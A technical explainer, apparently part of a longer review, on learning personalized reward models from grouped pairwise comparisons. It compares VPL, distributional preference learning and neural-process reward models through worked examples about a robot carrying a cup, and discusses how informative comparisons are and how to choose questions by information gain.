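1. Multiply and divide by q(z) inside the integral. This changes nothing, but the integral is now an average over draws from q:

   log p(y) = log E_q[p(y | z) p(z) / q(z)]

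2. Move the logarithm inside the average. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. For the numbers 1 and 9, the log of the average is 1.61 and the average of the logs is 1.10. Therefore:

   log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y | z) + log p(z) − log q(z)]

3. Collect the last two terms. Their average is minus the KL divergence, a measure of how far q is from the prior:

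   log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound because p(y) is known in statistics as the evidence. We can estimate its first part with a few draws from q, and the second part has an exact formula when both distributions are Gaussian. The two sides differ by the KL divergence from q to the true posterior given by Bayes' rule, so for a given reward model, the best possible encoder output is that posterior.

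The reconstruction term, E_q[log p(y | z)], is high when the encoder picks values of z that make the user's real answers probable. The KL term favours outputs close to the prior. The cup shows how they balance after a user has preferred A once:

| Encoder's probability of "speed user" | Reconstruction term | KL term | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 (the prior) | −1.13 | 0 | −1.13 |
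| 0.88 (the exact posterior) | −0.37 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | −0.13 | 0.69 | −0.82 |

An encoder that stays at the prior has no KL penalty but fits the answer poorly. An encoder that becomes certain fits it best, but its KL penalty is larger than one answer justifies. The exact posterior gives the highest total, −0.69. The gap is then zero, because this total equals the logarithm of 0.5, the true probability of the answer.

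### Scoring answers the encoder has not seen

The bound holds for any q, so the encoder can compute q from some of a user's answers while the reconstruction term scores others. Poddar and colleagues write their objective this way. For a context set C and another pair from the same user, training maximizes

E_q(z | C)[log p(y | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z))

averaged over users and pairs. (Their pseudocode instead encodes and scores the same batch of answers.) Scoring a new pair creates a difficulty, however, when there is only one new answer for each KL term.

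If the encoder has seen enough answers to be certain of a cup user's type, the average log-probability of the next answer rises from −0.69 to −0.37, a gain of 0.33, but the KL term subtracts 0.69. The objective is therefore higher if the model ignores z and gives A and B equal reward. A more cautious encoder does not solve the problem, because the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of one answer from an unknown user, and in this example a pooled model already predicts that answer as well as possible.

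Scoring more answers per KL term can make certainty about the user worthwhile. Three new answers gain 0.98 in total, which exceeds the KL penalty of 0.69. Multiplying the KL term by a weight β below about 0.47 makes certainty worthwhile even with one new answer. The choice of β therefore has a large effect on whether VPL learns to personalize. If the encoder learns to ignore the user, this is called posterior collapse, which *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found in some VPL models.

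### One training step

The following step uses a z with one dimension, a standard Gaussian prior and made-up numbers.

1. Draw a user from the training data. Take several of that user's labelled pairs as the context set and another pair to score.
2. Feed the context set to the encoder, including which option the user preferred in each pair. It outputs a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.
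3. Sample z by drawing a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and setting z = 1.2 + 0.5ε. If ε is −0.4, z is 1.0.
4. Compute the rewards for the new pair. If r(A, z) is 1 and r(B, z) is −1, the model predicts A with probability 0.88. The user did choose A, so the prediction loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13.
5. Compute the KL term, ½(1.2² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²), which is 1.04. With β at 0.1 it adds 0.10, for a total loss of 0.23.
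6. Adjust the weights of both networks slightly to reduce the total loss.

Writing the sample as mean plus noise allows the error in predicting an answer to train the encoder as well as the reward model. The random number ε doesn't depend on the encoder, so we can calculate how a small change in the mean or standard deviation would have changed the loss.

Over many training steps, users who give similar answers tend to get similar values of z, because the same reward function predicts all their answers. Since z is sampled, the reward model must also predict each user's answers from a range of values around that user's mean, which discourages it from assigning unrelated reward functions to nearby points.

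### What happens with a new user

The robot shows a new user a few pairs and records which option they prefer in each. In one forward pass, the encoder turns these answers into the mean and variance of a distribution over z, and the robot samples a z from it. This doesn't change any network weights. The user's reward function is r(s, z), and a policy π(a | s, z), trained in advance, takes the same z as input.

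The KL term also helps the policy handle new users. There is no particular user to infer during policy training, so Poddar and colleagues draw z from the prior and train the policy to maximize the corresponding reward, after rescaling rewards to make them comparable across values of z. Because the KL term keeps the encoder's outputs near the prior, a new user's z is more likely to lie in a region where the policy was trained. ANOLE gets a similar benefit by taking its candidates from the training tasks.

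The width of the posterior also indicates how much uncertainty remains about the user. If a user has answered only questions that everyone answers the same way, a well-trained encoder should output a wide distribution, and Poddar and colleagues report high-variance posteriors after uninformative questions. A single draw from a wide posterior could give the wrong type of user, so the robot would do better to ask another question, which the posterior can help it choose.

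### How Poddar and colleagues built it

They used different networks for simulated robots and for language models, where z adjusts the reward for a written response.

| | Robot control | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 256 units | A small network for each pair, then self-attention |
| Dimensions of z | 8, 16 or 32 | 512 or 1,024 |
| Comparisons in the context set | 2, 4, 8 or 16 | Up to 8 |
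| KL weight β | Varies between 0 and 1 | 0.0001 or 0 |

The control networks are small by current standards, and the reward model has the same two hidden layers as the encoder. Training used 5,000 annotated sets for a maze task and 10,000 for one where a robot arm moves a box. A new user can answer as few as two questions only because the training data already contains so many answers.

Kalra and colleagues criticize VPL for needing a fixed number of comparisons. Its first layer expects an input of fixed size, so they had to train a new model for each number of comparisons. A network like this can also give a different z when the same answers are entered in a different order.

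Both problems are limited to the control encoder and need not arise in the language version of VPL. There, a pretrained language model first turns each prompt and response into a vector, and a small network combines the two vectors in a comparison. A self-attention layer then processes the encoded comparisons together, so the importance of each can depend on the others, and produces the mean and variance of z. Self-attention accepts any number of comparisons, and one of the language datasets has context sets of two to eight.

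The prior is a Gaussian whose mean starts at 0 and variances at 1, and both can change during training. Letting them change improved performance and made training more stable in the control experiments. Poddar and colleagues don't explain why, but one likely reason is that a fixed prior penalizes the encoder when the training users' z values cluster away from the prior's mean, even if the cluster is sensible. A prior that can move to the cluster penalizes only the differences between users.

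For control tasks, the KL weight follows a cosine curve between 0 and 1, with a new cycle every quarter of training. While the weight is near zero, the encoder can put information about users into z with almost no penalty, and the reward model can learn to use it. As the weight rises, the encoder has to drop information that does not improve predictions enough to offset the penalty.

The language experiments hardly used the KL term. Its weight was 0.0001 on a dataset about pets and zero on the larger UltraFeedback datasets. With a weight of zero, the encoder still outputs a mean and a variance, but the objective no longer pulls them towards the prior and is no longer the evidence lower bound. There is then less reason to expect wide distributions for uninformative answers, because no term in the loss directly encourages a large variance.

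As they moved to larger datasets with more users, Poddar and colleagues also found it essential to show each training pair with several different context sets. They made four or eight copies of each pair and gave each copy its own random sample of the same user's other answers. A pool of 16 comparisons allows 12,870 different context sets of 8. If a pair always appeared with the same context set, the networks could memorize the combination. Varying the context sets encourages the encoder to extract what they have in common, which is the user's preferences.

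### Distributional preference learning and the toy experiment

Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, handles disagreement without inferring anything about individual users. For each option it outputs a distribution of rewards that represents how the option's value varies across the population. One version uses a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

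where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Suppose the means are 1 and 0. If each variance is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of answers will favour A. If each is 4.5, the prediction falls to 63%, because people differ more about what the options are worth. Another version assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced reward values, so its distribution can have more than one peak.

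The spread in distributional preference learning comes from hidden differences between answers and remains even with unlimited data. But the variance in VPL's posterior measures uncertainty about one user, and should shrink as that user answers more questions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use it to detect those differences. Their measure, r², is the share of the total variation in reward that the option explains. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot responses, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The Gaussian version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The drop reveals the mixture, even though the model's input didn't include which of the two each rater had judged.

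The spread can also be used to make cautious choices. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Ranking responses by a low estimate of their reward, taken from the version with evenly spaced values, reduced this to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A robot could use the same approach to avoid behaviour that some users would strongly dislike.

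The model could not learn that this user wants the cup carried slowly, because it has no input for the user. The formula also treats the rewards of A and B as independent draws, so at best the model would learn that the rewards for both ways of carrying the cup vary widely. It would not learn that the people who like one way dislike the other.

Poddar and colleagues compared the three approaches on a toy problem with options along a line and four simulated annotators, each with a bell-shaped reward curve. An annotator chooses A over B with a probability equal to the height of the curve at A divided by the sum of its heights at A and B. An annotator whose curve peaks at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 chooses 0.5 over 2 about 87% of the time, while one whose curve has the same width but peaks at 2 does so about 25% of the time.

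The single reward model averaged the annotators' four curves. Distributional preference learning captured the uncertainty from mixing the annotators but could not separate their curves. VPL recovered each annotator's curve.

The result confirms that VPL works as designed on a problem that suits it. VPL had an advantage over the other two models because it also received a set of answers from the annotator whose reward it had to predict, and the other models had no way to use that information. The toy problem shows what a model can gain from those answers, but four clearly distinct reward functions are an easier case than a population whose preferences vary by degrees.

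### Does the extra machinery do harm when everyone agrees?

A designer may not know in advance whether users' preferences differ. If they do not, VPL adds parameters and a source of noise for no benefit, and might predict worse than a plain reward model.

Poddar and colleagues checked this with a single type of simulated user, who always preferred the more honest response. The responses came from UltraFeedback, which scores language-model responses separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The single reward model predicted 77.04% of the test answers correctly and VPL 77.16%. This difference is too small to count as an advantage for VPL, but there was no sign of a loss in accuracy.

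This result is reassuring about accuracy, but only on one language dataset. It does not show that the encoder was working well, because an encoder that ignored its input would lose no accuracy when there is only one type of user. It also does not rule out a loss in robot control, where the networks, the amount of data and the KL weight are all different.

### Does VPL need to know who answered?

VPL's only requirement beyond those of ordinary preference learning is a set of comparisons from the same person. Poddar and colleagues consider this easy to meet because researchers often ask each annotator a batch of questions.

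Kalra and colleagues state the requirement more strongly, writing that VPL assumes access to annotator identities and conditions its latent variable on them. The second claim is inaccurate, because the encoder receives comparisons without names, account numbers or other personal details. A designer could give each person a random code, group the answers by code and then delete the codes, and VPL would train exactly as before. It can also infer z for someone who was not in the training data, which would be impossible if it looked up a stored vector for each known identity.

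Kalra and colleagues are right that VPL cannot train on data in which nothing links one answer to another. One of the two versions of their own method has access to annotator identities, but uses them only to tell whether two preferred clips came from the same annotator, so "identity" in their paper means a link between answers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses "identity information" to mean demographic details and preset preference categories, and lists VPL as needing only preference pairs. Both descriptions are defensible, but it is clearer to say that VPL requires answers grouped by person.

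The project page by Poddar and colleagues, by contrast, understates VPL's data needs by describing it as working "without additional user-specific data". VPL needs no user profile, but it does need a context set, which is user-specific data, for every user in training and every new user afterwards. Other robot methods have similar needs. For example, the clustering method from Kim and colleagues also starts with a separate set of labels for each user.

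Grouping answers by person reduces privacy even without names, since a long record of one person's choices can reveal more than the same answers scattered through a crowd. It also reduces the amount of usable data. Ryan and colleagues started with 33,000 chatbot conversations from 13,383 people, or about 2.5 each. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, then filtered for questions that left room for personal taste and for pairs on which automatic judges disagreed, which left 131 people. The later filters account for some of that drop, but even a dataset that records who gave every answer can contain too few answers per person to train an encoder.

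The anonymous version of Kalra and colleagues' method shows what a system can learn without links in the training data. It turns each clip into a vector and subtracts the rejected clip's vector from the preferred one's. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main directions of variation, to extract a few directions from these differences. In the cup example, half the differences would point towards speed and half towards care. The method would find that axis and keep both ends as possible preferences.

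Users who are indifferent to speed would produce the same anonymous data, so training cannot establish whether anyone cares about it. The method instead uses the new user's answers to set how much weight each direction receives. Those answers must all come from one person, so even this method needs linked answers when it personalizes.

Linking training clips from the same annotator still seems to help. On a simulated humanoid, the version trained with these links correctly predicted 88% of held-out answers, compared with 78% for the version trained without them. On a simulated reaching task, both scored about 93%. The two versions also summarize clips differently, which may account for some of the gap on the humanoid.

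## How do neural-process reward models differ?

Like VPL, neural-process reward models learn from comparisons grouped by person and condition one shared reward model on what an encoder extracts from the context set. But in the version built for comparisons, the encoder outputs a single vector instead of a distribution over z, and training has no KL term. The method is simpler than VPL, and one trained model can handle anywhere from zero to ten comparisons, but its output no longer distinguishes a user who has no preference from one the robot knows nothing about.

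### A distribution over functions

An ordinary neural network learns one function from a large dataset and keeps it after training. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, starts with a distribution over many possible functions and narrows it as observations arrive. It adapts quickly, but its computation time grows with the cube of the number of data points, and the designer has to choose a formula for how the function's values at different points are related.

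*Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) combined the two by training a network on many small datasets, each from a different function. For example, each function might give one person's reward for carrying a cup at different speeds, with some curves peaking at 0.3 metres per second and others at 1. After training on many such curves, a network can guess most of a new one from three points on it.

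Garnelo and colleagues write every function as F(x) = g(x, z), where g is one shared network and z is a random vector, so each sampled z defines a whole function. The shared reward model r(s, z) has the same form, with states as inputs and rewards as outputs.

An encoder turns each observed input-output pair into a vector. An aggregator averages these vectors, and the decoder g uses the result to predict the output at any new input. Computation grows only linearly with the number of observed pairs. In one-dimensional tests, curves sampled after a single observation varied widely away from that point. With 10 and then 100 observations, they moved closer to the true curve.

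The average can feed into the decoder in two ways. In a latent neural process, it sets the mean and variance of a Gaussian over z. In a conditional neural process, it becomes a fixed embedding, which *Sparse Gaussian Neural Processes* (2025) treats as a posterior that has shrunk to a single point. The conditional form is trained by maximizing the probability of the target outputs it has to predict. The latent form has to average over z, so it is trained with a lower bound, as VPL is.

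The bound that Garnelo and colleagues use has a different KL term from VPL's. With C for the context points and T for the targets, it is

E_q(z | C, T)[log p(T | z)] − KL(q(z | C, T) ‖ q(z | C))

The encoder runs once on all the points and once on the context alone, and the KL term penalizes the difference between the two outputs. VPL instead penalizes any move away from a prior that all users share. In the earlier cup calculation, being certain of the user's type added a KL penalty of 0.69 and gained only 0.33 on one new answer, so ignoring the user gave a better score. With the neural-process bound, if the context already identifies the user's type, the new answer barely changes the encoder's output, so the KL term is close to zero and the gain of 0.33 remains.

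The conditional form avoids the bound, but it predicts each target separately given the context, as *In-Context In-Context Learning with Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) makes explicit. Before any comparison, it therefore gives a cup user a 25% chance of choosing A twice, as a pooled model does, instead of the correct 39%. In a latent neural process, each z gives one complete function, which *The Neural Process Family* (2022) calls capturing global uncertainty. Each z therefore represents one consistent user, so the model can represent the 39% chance.

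### How NP-BTL turns comparisons into a reward

Kobalczyk and colleagues applied the conditional form to comparisons and called the result NP-BTL, after neural processes and the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, another name for Bradley-Terry. It works as follows:

1. Join the preferred option and the rejected option, always in that order, and pass them through an inner network h₁, which outputs a vector of 256 numbers.
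2. Average these vectors over the whole context set.
3. Pass the average through an outer network h₂ to get z.
4. Feed z and a new option y into the reward network, which outputs one number.

As a formula, with w for a winner and l for a loser:

z = h₂( [h₁(w₁, l₁) + … + h₁(w_N, l_N)] / N )

The rewards then go into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

Suppose the inner network output only two numbers per comparison, and three comparisons gave (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1). Their average is (1, 1) regardless of the order of the comparisons. A fourth comparison could change the average, but it would still be two numbers, so the outer network's input size stays the same. The order within each pair does matter, because the winner's position encodes which option was preferred.

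Kobalczyk and colleagues train NP-BTL with the loop described earlier, drawing between 0 and 10 comparisons as context and scoring 20 targets at each step. The loss is the sum of −log p over the targets. Because the context size varies randomly, the model learns to handle every size in that range with the same weights. With an empty context, it can at best learn a pooled reward.

Their code follows neural-process convention by including the context pairs in the targets, so it separates context from held-out answers less strictly than the basic training loop does. With ten comparisons in the context, the encoder has already received half of the 20 scored answers. Part of the training signal therefore rewards storing the answers. This doesn't inflate the published accuracies, which count only unseen pairs.

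### What averaging loses

An average does not depend on the order of the answers, but it also discards how many there were. The cup example shows why this matters. Let the inner network output +1 for each answer in favour of A and −1 for each answer in favour of B:

| Answers | Exact probability of "speed user" | Sum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A | 0.98 | 2 | 1 |
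| A, A, B | 0.88 | 1 | 0.33 |

Doubling the sum gives the log-odds, so the sum is enough to apply Bayes' rule. The average is the same for one answer as for two identical answers, so it loses the difference in evidence. It also differs between the first and third rows, which should lead to the same conclusion.

The same is true beyond two types of user. The log posterior is the log prior plus one term per comparison, up to a constant. If each vector were large enough to hold its comparison's term for every possible z, adding the vectors would lose no information about z. PEARL's encoder accumulates evidence similarly, because multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions.

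The simulated users in the experiments by Kobalczyk and colleagues never make mistakes, so asking one of them the same question twice adds no information, and ignoring the number of comparisons does little harm. Real people make mistakes, and a robot should be more confident after five consistent answers than after one. Designers can account for the number of comparisons by using a sum or by giving that number to the outer network as an extra input.

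For text, Kobalczyk and colleagues summed the comparisons' vectors after a layer of multi-head attention had adjusted each one in light of the others. Bayes' rule does not require the attention layer if each answer depends only on z and the pair shown. But 256 numbers cannot record what a comparison implies for every possible user, and attention can help select what to keep. It could also help when mistakes are related, for example if a user misunderstood the instructions and answered several questions backwards.

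Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, found a different problem with averages. They proved that a one-layer transformer can stay wrong about some users, even with unlimited comparisons, if it averages a user's answers, each multiplied by the difference between the two options' features, and applies a fixed linear map.

In the cup example, a user whose reward difference is 2 chooses A 88% of the time, so the average of the +1 and −1 answers approaches 0.76. For a user with a difference of 4, it approaches 0.96. A linear map that turns 0.76 into 2 turns 0.96 into about 2.5, so it predicts that the second user will choose A 93% of the time instead of 98%. More answers don't correct this error, because they only bring the average closer to 0.96.

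The obstacle in Sun and colleagues' proof is the linear map, so their theorem does not support their broader conclusion that binary comparisons are insufficient for adapting to unseen users, even with expressive transformers. In the cup case, an average of 0.96 corresponds only to a difference of 4, and a nonlinear function such as NP-BTL's outer network could learn that correspondence. Sun and colleagues' remedy is still useful when there are few answers. They add the time a person takes to answer, which carries information about the strength of the preference, and report better predictions for unfamiliar users on both synthetic data and records of human decisions.

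Attention does not guarantee that a model uses the answers properly either. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model reward models that receive a user's past comparisons as text in the prompt. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in these comparisons describes a user with the opposite tastes, but on average it changed only 14% of the predictions that had been correct.

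The models did use the context, since adding it raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. For each comparison, their method adds a term to some of the model's weights. The term is built from the preferred response minus the rejected one, so swapping the labels reverses its sign. The method beat the best existing ones by up to 5.85 percentage points. Anyone building an encoder for a robot could easily run the same label-swapping test.

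### How much does VPL's distribution add?

NP-BTL can make sensible predictions under uncertainty, but it doesn't record where the uncertainty comes from. After a cup user has chosen A once, the right prediction is a 79% chance of A next time, which NP-BTL can express only by giving A a reward 1.3 higher than B. It would assign the same two rewards for a user who has a mild preference for speed and whom the robot has questioned for an hour. But asking another question would be valuable for the new user and a waste of time for the familiar one.

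With VPL, the first user should have a wide posterior and the second a narrow one. This advantage depends on the encoder's variance being accurate, but the KL weight was zero in VPL's largest language experiments. Without the KL term, VPL's objective is close to NP-BTL's, except that VPL samples z, which adds noise during training.

Leaving out the KL term also means that NP-BTL isn't penalized for encoding information about the user, which removes one cause of posterior collapse. But it makes a robot's policy harder to train, because VPL trains its policy on values of z drawn from the prior, and NP-BTL has no prior. A designer would have to encode context sets from the training users and train the policy on the resulting embeddings.

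Kobalczyk and colleagues present their approach as a generalization of VPL, which they describe as conditioned on a fixed number of comparisons. Kalra and colleagues make the same criticism of VPL. This description is accurate for VPL's control encoder but not for its language encoder, which Poddar and colleagues gave between one and four comparisons on the pets dataset.

Variational training doesn't cause the limit either, since a latent neural process combines a variational objective with an averaging encoder. A designer who wants both a posterior and a variable number of comparisons can keep VPL's objective and replace the control encoder. NP-BTL has a small advantage here because its training includes the case of no comparisons, where VPL would have to fall back on its prior.

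### Helpfulness versus honesty

The main test of NP-BTL used the helpfulness and honesty scores in UltraFeedback. Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated two equally common types of user, one who always picks the more helpful response and one who always picks the more honest one. They kept only the pairs on which the two types disagreed, leaving 28,763 for training and 3,509 for testing. The reward models received the text of the responses as vectors from the language model Llama-3-8B, but not the scores.

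A single reward model trained on both types of user scored 50%, which was inevitable because any fixed answer on a conflicting pair is right for one type and wrong for the other. NP-BTL became more accurate as the context grew, and with ten comparisons it nearly matched two reward models each trained on one type.

The separate models don't have to infer what the user wants, so their errors reflect how hard it is to judge helpfulness or honesty from text. NP-BTL does slightly worse because it has to infer the user's type. Both types label pairs from the same pool, so NP-BTL must infer the type from the answers themselves, and shortcuts like those Wang and colleagues suspected would not reveal it.

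The setting is also favourable because there are only two types of user, the two types disagree on every pair, and users make no mistakes. A perfect judge of honesty and helpfulness could therefore identify a user's type from a single answer. NP-BTL needed several, probably because it had to learn from the same data what distinguishes an honest response from a helpful one.

Two further experiments went beyond two types of user. The first added a third type that valued truthfulness, and NP-BTL again matched the separate models at ten comparisons, although the embeddings of honesty and truthfulness users overlapped somewhat. In the second, each user weighed the qualities differently, for example 70% helpfulness and 30% honesty, and accuracy improved with more comparisons across the whole range of weights. These mixed preferences are closer to how people differ over a robot's speed, but the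 users were still simulated.

Poddar and colleagues ran a similar test of helpfulness against honesty. A single reward model scored 49.8%, and VPL scored 74.8% with GPT-2 and 76.4% with the larger Llama-2-7B. These figures don't show whether VPL or NP-BTL is better, because the two teams used different language models and filtered the pairs differently. The VPL test also had no separately trained models for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors came from misjudging the user.

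Kobalczyk and colleagues also built NP-DPO, a version without a separate reward model. It extends direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. The encoder's output rescales and shifts the signals inside the language model, so the same model can respond differently to different users without retraining. With up to six comparisons in training, the results followed the same pattern as NP-BTL's. The tests measured how well the model's probabilities ranked existing responses, but not whether users would prefer the text it wrote.

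### Evidence from control and robotics

The evidence for neural-process reward models so far comes mainly from language and synthetic data. *PABBO* (2025) describes a conditional neural process with a transformer that takes in pairwise preferences and proposes the next pair to compare. The method searches for the best point of an unknown function, which is a different problem from scoring a robot's behaviour at every step.

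The closest work in control is the reward transformer from Dong and colleagues. Like a conditional neural process, it maps a context to a function in one forward pass. On the reaching task, they trained it on 45 target positions and tested it on five others, with at most three trajectories as context for each new task.

In their training, the context is a single comparison, and the loss scores that same comparison. The network could therefore do well by giving a high reward to anything that resembles the preferred trajectory, without inferring where the target is. In NP-BTL's training, by contrast, at least ten of the 20 comparisons that the loss scores are always new to the encoder. However, the policies that Dong and colleagues trained outperformed low- and medium-quality behaviour in the context, which copying alone would hardly explain. Scoring other comparisons from the same task would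 test more directly whether the network infers the target.

NP-BTL's results on text may not carry over to robots, because they relied on a large pretrained model to represent each response. Kalra and colleagues point out that many robot-control problems lack such a model. An NP-BTL encoder for a robot arm would have to learn both what happens in a clip and what a preference for it implies about the user, possibly from only a few thousand labelled pairs.

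## How much can a few comparisons reveal, and which ones should the robot ask for?

Even a perfect encoder can learn no more about a user than the answers contain. One comparison supplies at most one bit, as Zhou and Biyik note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), so five answers can separate at most 32 types of user. In practice they separate far fewer, because some questions get the same answer from everyone and people make mistakes.

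### The best possible guess about a user

Kobalczyk and colleagues calculated the limit for a simple population. Every option has two scores, which for a robot might be speed and steadiness. Half the users always choose the faster option, the other half always choose the steadier one, and nobody makes mistakes. The two scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. After one answer about a random pair, the best possible guess about the user's type is wrong with probability

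1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

A pair conflicts when one option is faster and the other is steadier. The two types then choose differently, so the answer reveals the user's type. If one option is both faster and steadier, both types choose it, and the robot can only guess the type, which it gets wrong half the time. The error is therefore half the chance that the pair does not conflict, or (1 − c)/2, where c is the share of pairs that conflict.

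When speed and steadiness are unrelated, half the pairs conflict and the error is 25%. At a correlation of 0.7, about a quarter of the pairs conflict and the error rises to 37%. One answer is enough at a correlation of −1, where every pair conflicts, but no number of answers will help at a correlation of 1, because no pairs conflict.

Kobalczyk and colleagues give the formula for one answer, but the same reasoning works for n independent pairs. The robot has to toss a coin only if none of the pairs conflict, so the error is (1 − c)ⁿ / 2.

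| Share of pairs that conflict | Error after 1 answer | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45% | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A claim that a method needs only five comparisons is hard to judge without the conflict rate, the share of pairs on which user types disagree. The main language tests of NP-BTL and VPL used only pairs on which the two simulated types disagreed. The same encoders would need more answers on everyday pairs, where the types agree more often.

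Poddar and colleagues also ran a harder test with four types of user, who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. They removed only the pairs on which all four types agreed, so a context pair could still fail to separate some of them. VPL predicted 61.5% of answers correctly, down from 74.8% in their test with two types, while a single reward model rose from 49.8% to 53.5%. Less informative pairs probably explain part of VPL's drop, but its reward model also had to learn four qualities from text instead of two.

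### How close does a trained encoder come?

The toy problem with numbers from 0 to 1 lets us compare NP-BTL with a perfect method. The two types agree when both numbers are below 0.5 and disagree when both are above it. When one number is on each side, they disagree half the time. They therefore disagree on half of all random pairs.

A perfect method would answer 75% of questions correctly without knowing the user's type and 100% after learning it. After n random comparisons, it would know the type with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so its expected accuracy would be 75 + 25 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) percent.

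| Comparisons in the context set | NP-BTL's accuracy | Perfect method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

(An appendix by Kobalczyk and colleagues gives the range as −1 to 1. Only one pair in eight would then conflict, and accuracy without context would be about 94%, so the reported 75% fits only the range from 0 to 1.)

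NP-BTL does about as well with three comparisons as a perfect method does with one, and about as well with ten as a perfect method does with three. The encoder therefore wastes roughly two-thirds of the answers, which is a serious loss when a user will answer only a few questions.

Amortization may not explain all of this. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained the model very little, for at most 50 updates on 64 simulated users each, or 3,200 users in total. Averaging may also hurt, because one revealing comparison among ten contributes only a tenth of the average.

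In the problem with two scores, the same kind of encoder, with the same amount of training, came close to the best possible error after one answer. The difference between the winner's scores and the loser's shows which score the user followed. In the number problem, the encoder has to learn that preferences change at 0.5 and how this affects pairs on either side of it. Learning from robot clips is probably more like the number problem, so an encoder for them may also need more answers than the theoretical limit suggests.

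### Conflicting pairs in the training data

An encoder also needs conflicting pairs during training, because it learns to infer the user's type only from steps where the context reveals the type and a held-out answer depends on it. If a fraction c of pairs conflict, and a step uses one context pair and one held-out pair, both conflict with probability c². At a conflict rate of 25%, that is one step in 16.

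Kobalczyk and colleagues trained NP-BTL on three versions of the helpfulness and honesty data, in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the pairs conflicted, and tested each model on held-out pairs that always conflicted. Every model did worse as the share of conflicting pairs in its context fell, and the model trained on 50% conflicting pairs did clearly worse than the other two.

A robot designer should therefore show the same training pairs to several people and look for pairs on which they disagree. Asking some of the people twice would help rule out indifference as the cause of the disagreement.

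### More answers and wrong answers

Poddar and colleagues saw the effect of uninformative questions in Habitat-Tidy, a simulation in which a home robot puts away kitchen objects. Some users sort objects by material and others by function. The robot asks where a few objects belong, infers the user's system and then puts away another object. Its accuracy rose with the number of questions, because some objects go in the same place under both systems. If metal objects and tableware share a drawer, the robot can tell the two systems apart by asking about a plastic plate but not a metal fork.

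VPL was tested with wrong answers only on language models, by flipping some of the answers in the context set after training. With 25% of the answers flipped, VPL still predicted preferences better than a single reward model or distributional preference learning, and longer context sets made it more accurate. With 50% flipped, it did no better than the single reward model.

If there are two equally common user types, a correct answer about a pair they rank differently gives one bit of information about the user's type. If each answer has a 25% chance of being flipped, it gives only 0.19 bits. Going with the majority answer would then pick the wrong type 25% of the time after two answers, 16% after four and 7% after eight. If the chance of a flip is 50%, the answers are random, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

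More answers help only if the user's mistakes are independent. If a user has misunderstood the instructions, a longer context set will only make the encoder assign a higher probability to the wrong user type.

### Choosing a pair by information gain

A robot can avoid uninformative questions by calculating how much it expects to learn from each pair. The usual measure is information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over z of H(answer | z)

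H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. The first term is the robot's current uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew z, because people do not always choose the option with the higher reward. The difference between the two terms is how much the robot can expect to learn about the user from the answer.

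The table applies the formula to the cup example before the user has answered anything.

| Pair | Speed user picks first option | Care user picks first option | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the type is known | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast or slow carry | 88% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Short or long route, which only speed users care about | 88% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
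| Smooth or jerky carry | 88% | 88% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Two nearly identical carries | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A robot should not simply ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. In the last row, the two carries are nearly identical, so both types of user guess, and the answer is completely unpredictable but reveals nothing.

Repeating the same question also becomes less useful as the robot learns. After one answer for the fast carry, asking about fast and slow again has an expected gain of 0.21 bits. After two such answers, the expected gain is 0.04 bits. If the user instead chooses each carry once, the two answers cancel out and the expected gain returns to 0.47 bits.

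When z is a vector, the robot can estimate information gain by drawing many values of z from the posterior and averaging the answer probabilities they predict. This is easy when the encoder outputs a distribution, since each sample is only a short list of numbers. NP-BTL outputs one fixed vector, so the robot has no distribution to sample from.

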